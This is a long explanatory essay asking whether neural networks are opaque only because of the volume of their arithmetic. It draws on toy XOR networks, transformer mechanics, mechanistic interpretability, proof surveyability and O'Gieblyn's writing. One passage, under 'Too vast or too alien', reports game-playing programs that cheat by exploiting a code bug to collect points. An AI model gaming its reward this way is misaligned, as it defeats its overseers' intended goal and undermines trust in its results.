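# Is the arithmetic inside large neural networks understandable in principle, or is there only too much of it?

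## The arithmetic inside a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple calculations. Its many small units each pass a number to other units, a design loosely based on the brain. Engineers use such networks to recognise faces, translate text and generate images, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are also neural networks. The makers choose a general layout and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers inside until the outputs are good enough, without writing any rules for the task.

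Anyone can check any single calculation in a neural network by hand, since nearly all of them are additions and multiplications. Yet nobody can fully explain how a large network arrives at its answers. According to Scientific American, researchers understand language models "perfectly well" at one level, while some of the models' abilities baffle even their inventors. Some writers infer from the simplicity of the steps that only their number prevents understanding. To judge that inference, one has to know what the steps are, which requires only school arithmetic.

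### A network small enough to run by hand

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, does very little. It multiplies each incoming number by a fixed number, adds up the products, adds one more fixed number and applies a simple rule to the total. Goldt's *An introduction to neural networks* expresses this in one formula, as a nonlinearity applied to a weighted sum of inputs. A nonlinearity is any rule whose graph is not a straight line. A very common one keeps a positive total and replaces a negative total with zero. Mathematicians write it as max(0, z), the larger of 0 and the total z.

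A network's parameters are the numbers that stay the same whatever the input. Strictly, a weight is a parameter that multiplies and a bias is a parameter that adds, but researchers often call all of them weights. An activation is a number that the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so it changes with the input.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer computes its activations from the input, and each later layer computes its own from those of the layer before it, until the network produces an output. One run of this arithmetic from input to output is called a forward pass.

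The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. It has one layer of two neurons, h1 and h2, and a single output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville work through the same example in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). The network has nine parameters. The four weights from the inputs to the two neurons all equal 1, so they do not appear in the formulas. The two weights to the output are 1 and −2. The bias in h2 is −1, and the other two biases are 0. There are only four possible inputs, so every possible forward pass fits in a small table.

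| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or".

It is easy to see why the network gives the right answers. The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are 1. That count is the correct answer in the first three rows, but in the last it is 2 instead of 0. The neuron h2 is zero unless both inputs are 1, so subtracting it twice corrects the last row without changing the others.

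The network can't compute "exactly one of the two" without the max rule. Without it, the output would be some weighted sum a·x1 + b·x2 + c. For any such sum, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But for "exactly one of the two", the first pair must add up to 0 and the second to 2, so no choice of a, b and c works. Adding more layers of weighted sums would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

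The table shows every step this network performs, and the explanation after it shows what the steps are for: h1 counts, and h2 corrects the count. A person could fill in the table correctly without noticing that h2 is a correction. With only nine parameters, understanding the purpose of the steps takes little extra effort once the steps are known.

### How training sets the parameters

A person chose the nine numbers above, but in practice a procedure called training finds them, also by simple arithmetic. Suppose the last weight of the small network were −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output would then be 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. Lowering the weight slightly, to −1.1, reduces the output to 0.9, which is closer to 0. Raising it to −0.9 increases the output to 1.1, which is further away, so the weight should go down. Changing this weight doesn't affect the outputs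 for the other three inputs, because h2 is zero for all of them. Repeated small corrections in the same direction bring the weight close to −2.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, does this to all the parameters at once. Its core is one line of arithmetic:

new value = old value − step size × slope

The slope for a parameter is how fast the error grows as that parameter grows. Calculus makes it possible to find every slope by working backwards from the output, without testing each parameter separately. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* (2020) describes how errors travel back through the network layer by layer and the connections shift slightly to reduce future mistakes.

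A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers don't know in advance which parameter values would be good, so they start with random ones. The model then makes trillions of predictions, and after each one a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

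This is a search, and it can fail even where a solution exists. "Exactly one of the two" is the smallest case of a function called parity, which gives 1 when a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Goldt points out that a neural network can express parity exactly, but that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent. So training may not find a working set of parameters for a task, even when someone can write down a neat one.

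People write the program that trains a neural network. Gyges's blog essay *Do we understand how neural networks work?* lists the program's main ingredients: a stack of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), gradient descent, and an objective such as predicting the next word. The refinements can become very complex, and specialists spend careers on them, but a person wrote each one and other people can read it. Gradient descent then sets the network's parameters without recording what any of them is for. That is why, as Gyges remarks, people have to reverse engineer something they made themselves.

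### What a language model adds

A language model's program must convert text into numbers before it can do arithmetic on it. It first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It then looks up each token in a table that holds a separate list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token in the model's fixed vocabulary. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters.

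Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication, the same operation the small network uses. The network multiplies each number in a list by a weight and adds up the products to get one number, then repeats this with another row of weights to get the next. The neurons h1 and h2 use two rows of weights, (1, 1) and (1, 1). A layer of a large model uses thousands of rows, each with thousands of entries.

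The small network has no counterpart to attention, the operation that passes numbers from one token's position to another's. The model needs attention because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. The model multiplies the current token's list by one matrix to get a "query". It multiplies the lists of this token and the earlier ones by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each.

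The model then compares the query with each key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives one score per token. A short formula with exponentials and a division turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The model then averages the values, weighting each by its token's share. If two tokens have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first entries of their values are 10 and 20, then the first entry of the result is 0.9·10 + 0.1·20 = 11.

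A language model alternates attention with layers of ordinary neurons, dozens of times. At the end it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program uses these to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. These steps use only addition, multiplication, division, exponentials, roots and comparisons of size, all of which a pocket calculator can do.

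### How much arithmetic one token takes

Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, has 1 trillion parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had put them on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where anyone can download them.

Mistral AI's developer documentation, *Mistral Large 4*, lists a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for the model, of which 49 billion are active. The two figures differ because the model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which much of the network consists of parallel sub-networks and each token passes through only a few. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 of these experts, and each step uses four of them together with one that is always in use.

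As a rule of thumb, a network performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. As in the small network, each weight in a matrix multiplication is used in one multiplication, and the product is then added to a sum. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) sets out this count. It treats part of the work in attention separately because that part grows with the length of the text, so the rule underestimates the total for long texts.

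For Mistral Large 4, the rule gives 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who did one operation every second would need about 3,100 years to produce one token, which may be only half a word. An answer of 500 tokens would take about one and a half million years.

These figures are rough. Citing the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, news.at gives a slightly different count of 52 billion active parameters. That would mean 104 billion operations and about 3,300 years, which is not a substantial difference. Just reading all the parameters aloud, at one a second, would take more than 33,000 years.

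The trillion numbers are therefore public, but no person could read them all. Computers can, and the examples in the model card run the whole model on eight graphics processors. Running the arithmetic, however, produces the next token without explaining it. Quanta Magazine likens a full record of a model's parameters and activations to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not provide an explanation. They are of little help even in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

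### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from weights and activations, which algorithm a trained network carries out. Outputs alone are not enough for this, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, a second small network with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and output = h1 + h2 also computes "exactly one of the two", and its output matches that of the first network in all four cases. The first network counts and corrects, whereas in this one h1 detects "the first without the second", h2 detects "the second without the first", and the output adds them.

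This research often uses the terms "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents in its activations. In the first small network, h2 represents the feature "both inputs are 1". Large models seldom have one neuron per feature, because many features can share the same neurons, which is called superposition. Gyges describes a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers found a feature in the company's language model, Claude, that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the feature to stay on, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense. A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. If the first small network were inside a larger one, its neurons and their weights would form a circuit for "exactly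 one of the two".

These researchers can change any number in a network and run it again, as they did in the Golden Gate experiment, which gives them an advantage over most people who study brains. One common technique copies activations from one run into another. In the first small network, copying h2 = 0 from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2, as it should if h2 corrects the count. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used the same technique on language models to find where certain facts are stored. It also reports that even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence of location than it first appears.

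## The claim that only volume makes a network incomprehensible

One explanation for why nobody understands a language model is that nobody can get through the arithmetic, since producing a single token by hand would take a person about 3,100 years. The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn has written about machines that exceed human understanding in a 2019 essay and in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), a book about the religious ideas that survive in talk about technology. She emphasizes both the scale of these machines and the idea that they are alien to human reason. The second idea counts against the claim that volume is the only obstacle.

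### AlphaGo's move

O'Gieblyn's 2019 essay *Good Shepherds* starts from a 2016 match in Seoul, in which Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, lost to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind. During the match, AlphaGo made a move so odd that everyone in the room thought it was a mistake, and a former champion said he had never seen a human play it. The move proved decisive. According to O'Gieblyn, even AlphaGo's creator could not explain it. O'Gieblyn's book also describes the match, as Becca Rothfeld mentions in a New York Times review quoted in American Go E-Journal (2021).

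O'Gieblyn contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers gave Deep Blue its rules, whereas AlphaGo studied hundreds of thousands of human games and developed its own strategies. She writes that programs like AlphaGo process "data on a scale so vast", and form models so complex, that even their creators cannot work out how they reach their conclusions.

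The move is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a program with hand-written rules can also startle an expert. In *Chasm of comprehension*, Wei quotes Kasparov on a February 1996 game in which Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. Kasparov had believed that no computer would ever make such a move. He also found it very human, though, which nobody said of AlphaGo's move.

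People did make some sense of AlphaGo's move. Fan Hui, a European champion who had advised the AlphaGo team, saw after about ten seconds how the new stone worked together with the black stones already on the board. The developers could also look up how unusual the move was. According to an exhibition text on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. But neither Fan Hui nor the developers could say how the arithmetic inside AlphaGo had selected the move, which is what the volume claim is about.

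O'Gieblyn's phrase about scale also refers to data, and a large amount of data is not the same as a large amount of arithmetic. If someone trained the nine-parameter network of the previous section on a billion examples, it would still have nine parameters, and anyone could still work through it in a minute. A huge training set makes a network harder to follow only if it makes the network itself large or complicated.

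### Anderson's case against asking why

Chapter 11 of the book links the problem of scale to an article by Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine Wired. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) argued that scientists with enough data can do without theories because "correlation is enough". One of his examples was Google's search engine, which ranked web pages by their incoming links without any account of why one page was better than another. Another was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced genetic material from the ocean and discovered thousands of species. Venter could say almost nothing about how these organisms looked or lived, but Anderson thought it was enough to have a genetic sequence unlike any other in the database.

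Bownds (2023), in the blog post *The Data Deluge*, reproduces passages from chapters 11 and 12 of O'Gieblyn's book. In one that comes close to the volume claim, O'Gieblyn paraphrases Anderson's view that data cannot tell people why something happens because the variables are "too legion", and that perhaps people should stop asking and trust the algorithms. Readers could easily mistake this for her own opinion. Edwards (2021), in *All the Eternal Questions*, a review of the book, attributes the advice to Anderson and quotes O'Gieblyn's disagreement with it. She thinks people who follow it give up the duty to decide for themselves what justice, morality and a good life are.

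Anderson's examples also differ from a trained network. Anyone can understand the method of counting links, even though it leaves the quality of the page unexplained, whereas the method a large neural network uses is itself unexplained. A scientist could reject everything Anderson says about theories and still not know how the network works.

O'Gieblyn counters Anderson by citing the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who replied that nobody makes a scientific theory for an angel to appreciate. "Its purpose is human comprehension," he wrote. Lanier was writing about science, but his remark applies rather well to the volume claim. Someone who says that only the number of steps makes a network unintelligible is saying, in effect, that an angel with endless time and a perfect memory would understand it. That may be true, but by Lanier's standard an account that only an angel could understand is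 not yet a theory of the network.

### Too vast or too alien

In the essay, O'Gieblyn also writes that AI minds "differ radically" from those that evolved in nature. Her examples are programs that learn to play video games and cheat in ways that would not occur to a human player, such as exploiting a bug in the code to collect points.

The book puts the same thought in theological terms. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, taught that God decides who is saved regardless of what people do, for reasons no human can know. O'Gieblyn compares today's algorithms to this God, a "boundless alien deity" (quoted in Chicago Review of Books' *Blurred Lines in "God, Human, Animal, Machine"*). In *God, Human, Animal, Machine by Meghan O'Gieblyn*, Recto (2022) singles out this analogy for praise because people get no explanation for the dictates of either Calvin's God or machine learning.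 Bownds's selection shows that O'Gieblyn finds much the same comparison in the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari describes an ideology he calls "Dataism", which holds that the human brain can no more fathom the new algorithms than a Christian can fathom God's plan.

A thing can be hard to understand because it is too large or because its concepts are unfamiliar, and either can happen without the other. A large bank's accounts contain far more entries than one person could read, yet anyone who knows bookkeeping understands each entry and what the totals mean. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, but a beginner can see them all at a glance and still have no idea why a player has just resigned. A longer life would be enough to read the accounts, but it would help the beginner only if they also used it to learn the concepts of a good player.

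The volume claim implies that networks are like the accounts. If they are more like the chess position, the claim is false, however large they are. Calvin's God would be an extreme case of the second kind, since a believer with unlimited time would be no closer to understanding him. O'Gieblyn therefore gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile, although both could be partly true of the same network.

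Her examples of cheating do not show whether trained networks use concepts that people lack. The strategies were unexpected, but once somebody points out the bug, everyone can see why exploiting it earns points. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether they use such concepts.

### Job and the published network

O'Gieblyn's other biblical comparison is with Job, a righteous man who loses his children, wealth and health and demands to know why. In the biblical scholar Ehrman's summary, God replies that he is not going to explain and that Job has no right to ask. O'Gieblyn thinks many people are now in Job's position, because a bank or an employer can use an algorithm to turn them away and they have no right to learn the reason.

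This describes the loan applicant well. A bank may know a good deal about its model and refuse to reveal it, as God refuses Job, but that kind of ignorance ends as soon as the bank opens its files. In *AI Book Club recording of God, Human, Animal, Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a sceptical member of the club raises a related doubt about the comparison with God, pointing out that very large companies make these systems to earn money. Companies, unlike Calvin's God, are subject to laws that can force them to disclose things.

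The comparison with Job works much less well for an engineer who has the whole network on a disk. When a company publishes all of a model's parameters, the engineer can read every number in it, including the activations, and still have no explanation, even though nobody is withholding anything. Job assumes that God has a reason and could state it. With a network, nobody knows in advance whether any statement shorter than the full list of numbers would answer the engineer's question. The engineer can, however, change a single detail of the network and run it again, which Job could not do with his life.

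The moral side of O'Gieblyn's argument does not depend on any of this. *Why Data Isn't Divine*, Jag Bhalla's review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes her comparison of Job with Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan declares that all God's glory is not worth the tears of one tortured child, and he would say so even if someone explained the divine plan to him. Similarly, a person can refuse to accept an algorithm's unexplained decision, whether the reasons for it are too numerous, too strange or merely secret.

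Bhalla remarks that O'Gieblyn does not make her position on the logical limits of data quite explicit. O'Gieblyn is no more explicit about whether volume alone makes a network incomprehensible. The passages that Bownds and the reviewers quote, like the essay's remarks on scale, leave open whether a network's individual steps are intelligible and whether the number of steps is the only obstacle to understanding it. Other writers have claimed, in whole or in part, that number is the only obstacle.

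### Writers who say that the workings are known

*LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* (2025), a blog essay by a programmer with long experience of neural networks, comes closest to stating this claim in full. It grants that tracing how a particular input passes through a language model is hard, though probably not as hard as people say, but it rejects the further claim that the workings are impossible to understand. It argues that people built these models and know the mathematics, since they even made the hardware that carries it out.

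The essay starts with a beginner's programming exercise to show how ordinary the mathematics is. A program counts which words follow which in a text. In "See Spot. See Spot run. Run Spot run.", the word "run" follows "Spot" two times out of three, and the third time the sentence ends. The program stores these probabilities in a table and uses them to choose each next word when it generates new text. According to the essay, a language model uses a neural network in place of the table.

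Comparing the network to a table fairly describes its task but leaves out how it performs that task. The table is easy to understand because a reader can trace every figure in it to particular places in the text. Nobody can do the same for a parameter of a large network, because training has adjusted it many times in response to many different passages.

*LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* also compares the makers of a language model to a C programmer. A compiler translates the programmer's code into instructions for the processor. The programmer knows what the program does without ever having seen these instructions. By the same reasoning, the makers of a model can know what it does even though they did not choose its weights.

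But the C programmer wrote the algorithm in a readable form, and the compiler only translated it. No readable version of a language model's algorithm ever existed. A closer comparison is someone who finds an old disk containing only processor instructions. That person can run the program and look up what each instruction does, but still has to work out what the program as a whole does.

The essay defends the analogy by saying that abstractions let people understand a process without understanding every step. This is true, but it doesn't support the claim that only volume makes a network incomprehensible. If a good abstraction can replace the steps, people may fail to understand a large network because they lack the abstraction, rather than the time to go through the steps.

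Robin K. Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, uses even more confident language in an essay for Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. The computer scientist Matt Welsh had written in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill replies, "We know exactly how deep learning works," and calls it a "white box". Taken alone, these phrases sound like the volume claim.

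Hill, however, attributes the puzzlement to a mistaken demand that the network's workings match familiar human concepts, not to volume. People who look inside a network that has learned to recognise dogs are baffled when they find no unit that stands for a wet nose or for fur. Hill asks why they expected one, since people may themselves recognise dogs by the gait or the tilt of the head while believing that they go by the nose and ears. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, yet everyone would be amazed to find those four in a network. If Hill is right, neither more time nor a smaller network would remove the difficulty.

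Gyges takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that nobody understands the result of training in any deep way, and calls this "a basic problem of scale". When a language model writes a poem, each word depends on every word of the request, the poem so far, a small random factor and the millions or billions of numbers in the network. Nobody can keep all that in mind at once. A computer can help trace the causes, but its summaries are usually either uninformative or still too long.

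The dispute over whether people "understand" networks is therefore partly about what the word means. Hill and Gyges agree that the arithmetic and the training method are known, and neither explains how a large network arrives at a particular answer. Their real disagreement is about why networks are hard to understand, which Gyges attributes mainly to the amount of arithmetic and Hill to the concepts.

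### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the volume claim out as an argument. It needs four premises:

1. Each operation in a network is intelligible.
2. The computation is nothing beyond its operations.
3. Whatever consists of intelligible steps is intelligible to someone who goes through them all.
4. Only the number of the steps prevents people from going through them all and so understanding the network.

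If all four are true, the volume claim follows. Anyone who rejects the claim has to reject at least one of them.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 if "intelligible" means that a person can check the operation. But people also call an operation intelligible when they know what it is for, and checking it may not show them that, even in the nine-parameter network. In this second sense, premise 1 is false of most operations in a large network. If the argument relies on the first sense, premise 3 has to justify the inference from being able to check the operations to knowing what they are for.

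Premise 2 is also fairly secure. Anyone who repeats the operations gets the same output, and nothing else is needed. *LLMs are Not Impossible to Understand* criticizes talk of "emergent behavior" partly because it makes the models sound unknowable. Gyges accepts that a network is only mathematics but thinks little follows from this, just as knowing that rivers are only water tells a person almost nothing about any given river.

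Premise 3 is the most doubtful of the four. It assumes that anyone who has checked each step will also have taken in the whole, but philosophers of mathematics distinguish these two abilities when they discuss proofs. A case from chapter 12 of O'Gieblyn's book raises a further problem. In the passages that Bownds reproduces, O'Gieblyn notes that some algorithms disadvantage black people without using race as a factor, because they rely on zip codes, income or earlier encounters with the police.

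Even a short formula can have effects that a person cannot discover from its arithmetic alone. Suppose a court computes a risk score as 2 × (number of earlier arrests) + 3 × (1 if the person lives in the eastern district, otherwise 0). Of two people with one earlier arrest each, the one from the eastern district scores 5 and the other scores 2. Anyone can follow every step. But the formula contains no information about who lives in the eastern district or whom the police tend to arrest, so a person who knew only the arithmetic would not discover that it gives one ethnic group higher scores than another.

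A defender of premise 3 can reply that this person understands the computation completely and only lacks information about the city. That seems right, but it makes the volume claim less interesting, because a defendant who asks why the court rated her a high risk wants to know about both the sum and the city.

Hill rejects premise 4, and O'Gieblyn's remarks about alien minds also count against it. Both suggest that people would remain puzzled after going through all the steps, because they would not recognise what the steps were about. Gyges does blame scale, but doubts that this obstacle can always be removed. A network that wastes nothing might have no explanation shorter than the network itself. Bhalla mentions a similar idea, computational irreducibility, which applies when the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it. In such cases the number of steps would be the problem,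 but calling the network intelligible and "merely" too large would be misleading.

Researchers can test premises 3 and 4 on small networks. If volume is the only obstacle, then a person who has worked through every operation of a network with a few dozen parameters should be able to explain how it gets its answers. If competent people do all the arithmetic and still can't explain the network, something other than volume must be stopping them. Success would prove less, because a large network might contain difficulties that a small one does not.

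## Following every step and understanding the whole

The claim that there is only too much arithmetic assumes that a person who followed every step of a computation would understand the whole. Philosophers have examined the same assumption about mathematical proofs, which also consist of small steps that a trained person can check. They call a proof surveyable if a mathematician can look through it and verify it. The term comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) explains that he linked it to whether people can reproduce a proof and recognise the copy as the same proof.

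Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, distinguished local surveyability, which is being able to check each step of a proof, from global surveyability, which is being able to take in the whole. Accounts of global surveyability vary slightly. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, describe it as grasping that the steps are sufficient to prove the theorem. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, describes it as understanding the proof's structure and general idea.

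The two can come apart even in six lines of arithmetic:

2 · 3 = 6

6 · 5 = 30

30 + 1 = 31

31 = 2 · 15 + 1

31 = 3 · 10 + 1

31 = 5 · 6 + 1

A child can check every line. Together, the lines show that 2, 3 and 5 are not the only prime numbers. Dividing 31 by any of the three leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so 31 must have one that is not on the list. The same procedure works for any finite list of primes, which is how Euclid showed that there are infinitely many.

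The third line adds 1 so that every division will leave a remainder. Adding 2 would have given 32, which is divisible by 2. A child who checks the lines one by one has no reason to think about this. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, argue that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. The plan here is to build a number that no prime on the list divides, and the child can check every line without discovering that plan.

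The six lines are only part of a proof, and a reader who also went through the missing sentences might get the point. Mathematicians write proofs for other people, so most proofs include sentences about what they are doing. But a record of a network's forward pass contains only the sums. If anything, then, following the steps is more likely to bring understanding in a proof than in a network.

### The four-colour theorem

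According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and picking the smallest of these. It then has two parts:

1. Every such map must contain at least one arrangement of neighbouring regions from a certain list.
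2. If a map that needs five colours contains any arrangement on the list, there is a smaller map that also needs five.

The smallest map would therefore not be the smallest, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

Alfred Kempe had tried the same strategy in 1879 with four cases, but his proof contained a mistake. Appel and Haken needed 1,834 cases, according to Duede and Davey (2024) in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. The computer part took more than 1,200 hours, and Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

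Lamberov concludes that this proof is globally but not locally surveyable. Its general idea and the connections between its main parts are clear, but no human can follow every elementary step. The number of steps is an obstacle only to checking the proof. Anyone who has read the outline above knows roughly how the proof works without having examined any of the 1,834 cases.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew the more dramatic conclusion that running the program used to prove the four-colour theorem was a kind of experiment. Traditionally, he argued, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable, meaning that someone could write it out in a formal language. This proof is convincing and formalizable, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore have to trust the computer, and its reliability is an empirical question.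 If Tymoczko was right, the theorem was the first mathematical truth that people knew from experience, and not by reasoning alone.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller argued that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller can't follow it, and so is a computer's proof that nobody can follow, provided the computer uses the usual methods. Duede and Davey also reject Tymoczko's conclusion, drawing on the philosopher Tyler Burge. A mathematician who relies on her memory of proving a result that morning is not experimenting on her brain. In Burge's view, a program that carries out the reasoning its makers would have carried out themselves is an aid to reason, much as memory is.

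Teller seems right about what makes something a proof. But he and Tymoczko were arguing about what kind of knowledge the computer gives, and a person can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. The mathematician Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought that mathematicians were unhappy because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and argues that a proof no human mathematician can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. That is probably too strong, since mathematicians could still use the theorem to prove others.

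No computer had printed out the full calculation, and Tymoczko conceded that such a printout would not "be of much use to human mathematicians". Secco and Pereira point out that he used "survey" sometimes for a look at the whole and sometimes for a check of every step. His remark suggests that he did not expect checking every step to provide a view of the whole, which counts against the claim that volume is the only obstacle.

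Duede and Davey compare Appel and Haken's program with an imaginary neural network. Appel and Haken chose the method their program followed, so they could say at any moment which case it was examining and what it was doing with that case. The imaginary network has learned to tell whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, can be coloured with four colours, and it has never made a mistake in tests. Its users might be able to say which graph it is working on, and they could look up any weight, but they could not say how it judges the graph.

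Both computations are too long to follow by hand, yet people understand only one of them, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Size may still matter, since Duede and Davey themselves blame the network's opacity partly on its huge number of dimensions, along with its nonlinearity and the way training sets its weights. The comparison is also limited, because Appel and Haken had a plan before there were any steps, whereas people studying a trained network have to work out the plan from the steps.

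### People who carry out rules they do not grasp

Two thought experiments describe someone who sees or performs every step of a process without understanding the whole. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. In a 1980 article, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules the person returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word.

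Leibniz wanted to show that perception cannot arise from a mechanism, and Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for a mind. A reader can reject both conclusions and still accept what the two philosophers assume about the visitor and the person in the room.

The best-known reply to Searle is that the room as a whole, with its rules and slips of paper, understands Chinese. People who give this reply still agree with Searle that the person carries out every step without understanding Chinese. The volume claim, by contrast, requires that the person carrying out the steps come to understand.

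An imaginary case can't prove that real people would be equally lost. The person in the room also doesn't know what the characters refer to, and no rule book of this kind contains that information. But ordinary arithmetic provides a similar example. As Thurston notes, people who see 3927 × 253 write one number above the other and draw a line underneath, as they learned at school. Many can finish the multiplication correctly without being able to explain why each new row has to move one place to the left.

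In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, do every calculation needed to produce the output. The nine-parameter network is simulatable, but a large language model is not. Size matters more than the type of model, since a compact neural network may pass the test while a very long list of simple rules fails it.

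Simulatability corresponds closely to local surveyability. Lipton lists it separately from decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. A person who simulates a model learns what it does with one input and has to start again for the next. This hardly matters for the nine-parameter network, which has only four possible inputs. But a network that takes twenty values, each 0 or 1, has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Even at a minute each, working through them all would take about two years without a break. Someone who knew that the network computed, say, whether most of the values are 1 could immediately give the answer for any input.

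### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr gave an influential account of what such a person still has to find out. He distinguished three levels of analysis for a system that processes information. The table below applies them to the nine-parameter network.

| Level | Question | Answer for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the system computing, and why? | Whether exactly one of the two inputs is 1 |
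| Algorithmic | What method does it use, and how does it represent the information? | It counts the inputs that are 1 and corrects the count when both are |
| Implementation | What carries the method out? | Nine numbers, and the sums, products and max rule that use them |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these levels to describe what researchers know about neural networks. They place the matrix multiplications, and the hardware that performs them, at the implementation level. Researchers know essentially everything about this level in a formal sense, but they lack an account at the higher levels, especially of the algorithm.

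The arithmetic does settle which algorithm a network uses, in the sense that two networks with exactly the same numbers use the same one. It does not follow that someone who knows the arithmetic also knows the algorithm. To state an algorithm, a person has to leave most of the numerical detail out, and the calculations themselves give no indication of what can go. For example, this network has different numbers from the first:

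h1 = max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2)

h2 = max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)

output = 0.1·h1 − 0.2·h2

Most of the parameters have changed, and both neurons produce values ten times as large. The network still counts and corrects, because the output weights cancel the factor of ten. In an earlier example, each neuron detected one input without the other, so the network gave the same outputs by a different method. A person must already have some idea of what the neurons are doing to see that only the change of method matters.

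Features in a large network seldom match single neurons, so it is also unclear which numbers belong together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers have to propose features and then look for evidence of them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

Full knowledge of a network's arithmetic can show that a proposed account of its algorithm is wrong, but somebody has to think of the account first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's actual activations. Someone who claims that a network counts and corrects, for example, can look for the count and the correction among its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can always find an account they understand, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They do not try to derive it from complete knowledge of the arithmetic.

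Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining a network's outputs one at a time is not enough either. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Common explanation methods can correctly identify the label as the part of the picture that mattered, but they do not explain why CLIP relied on it. A systematic study of the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to understand and let researchers predict similar ones.

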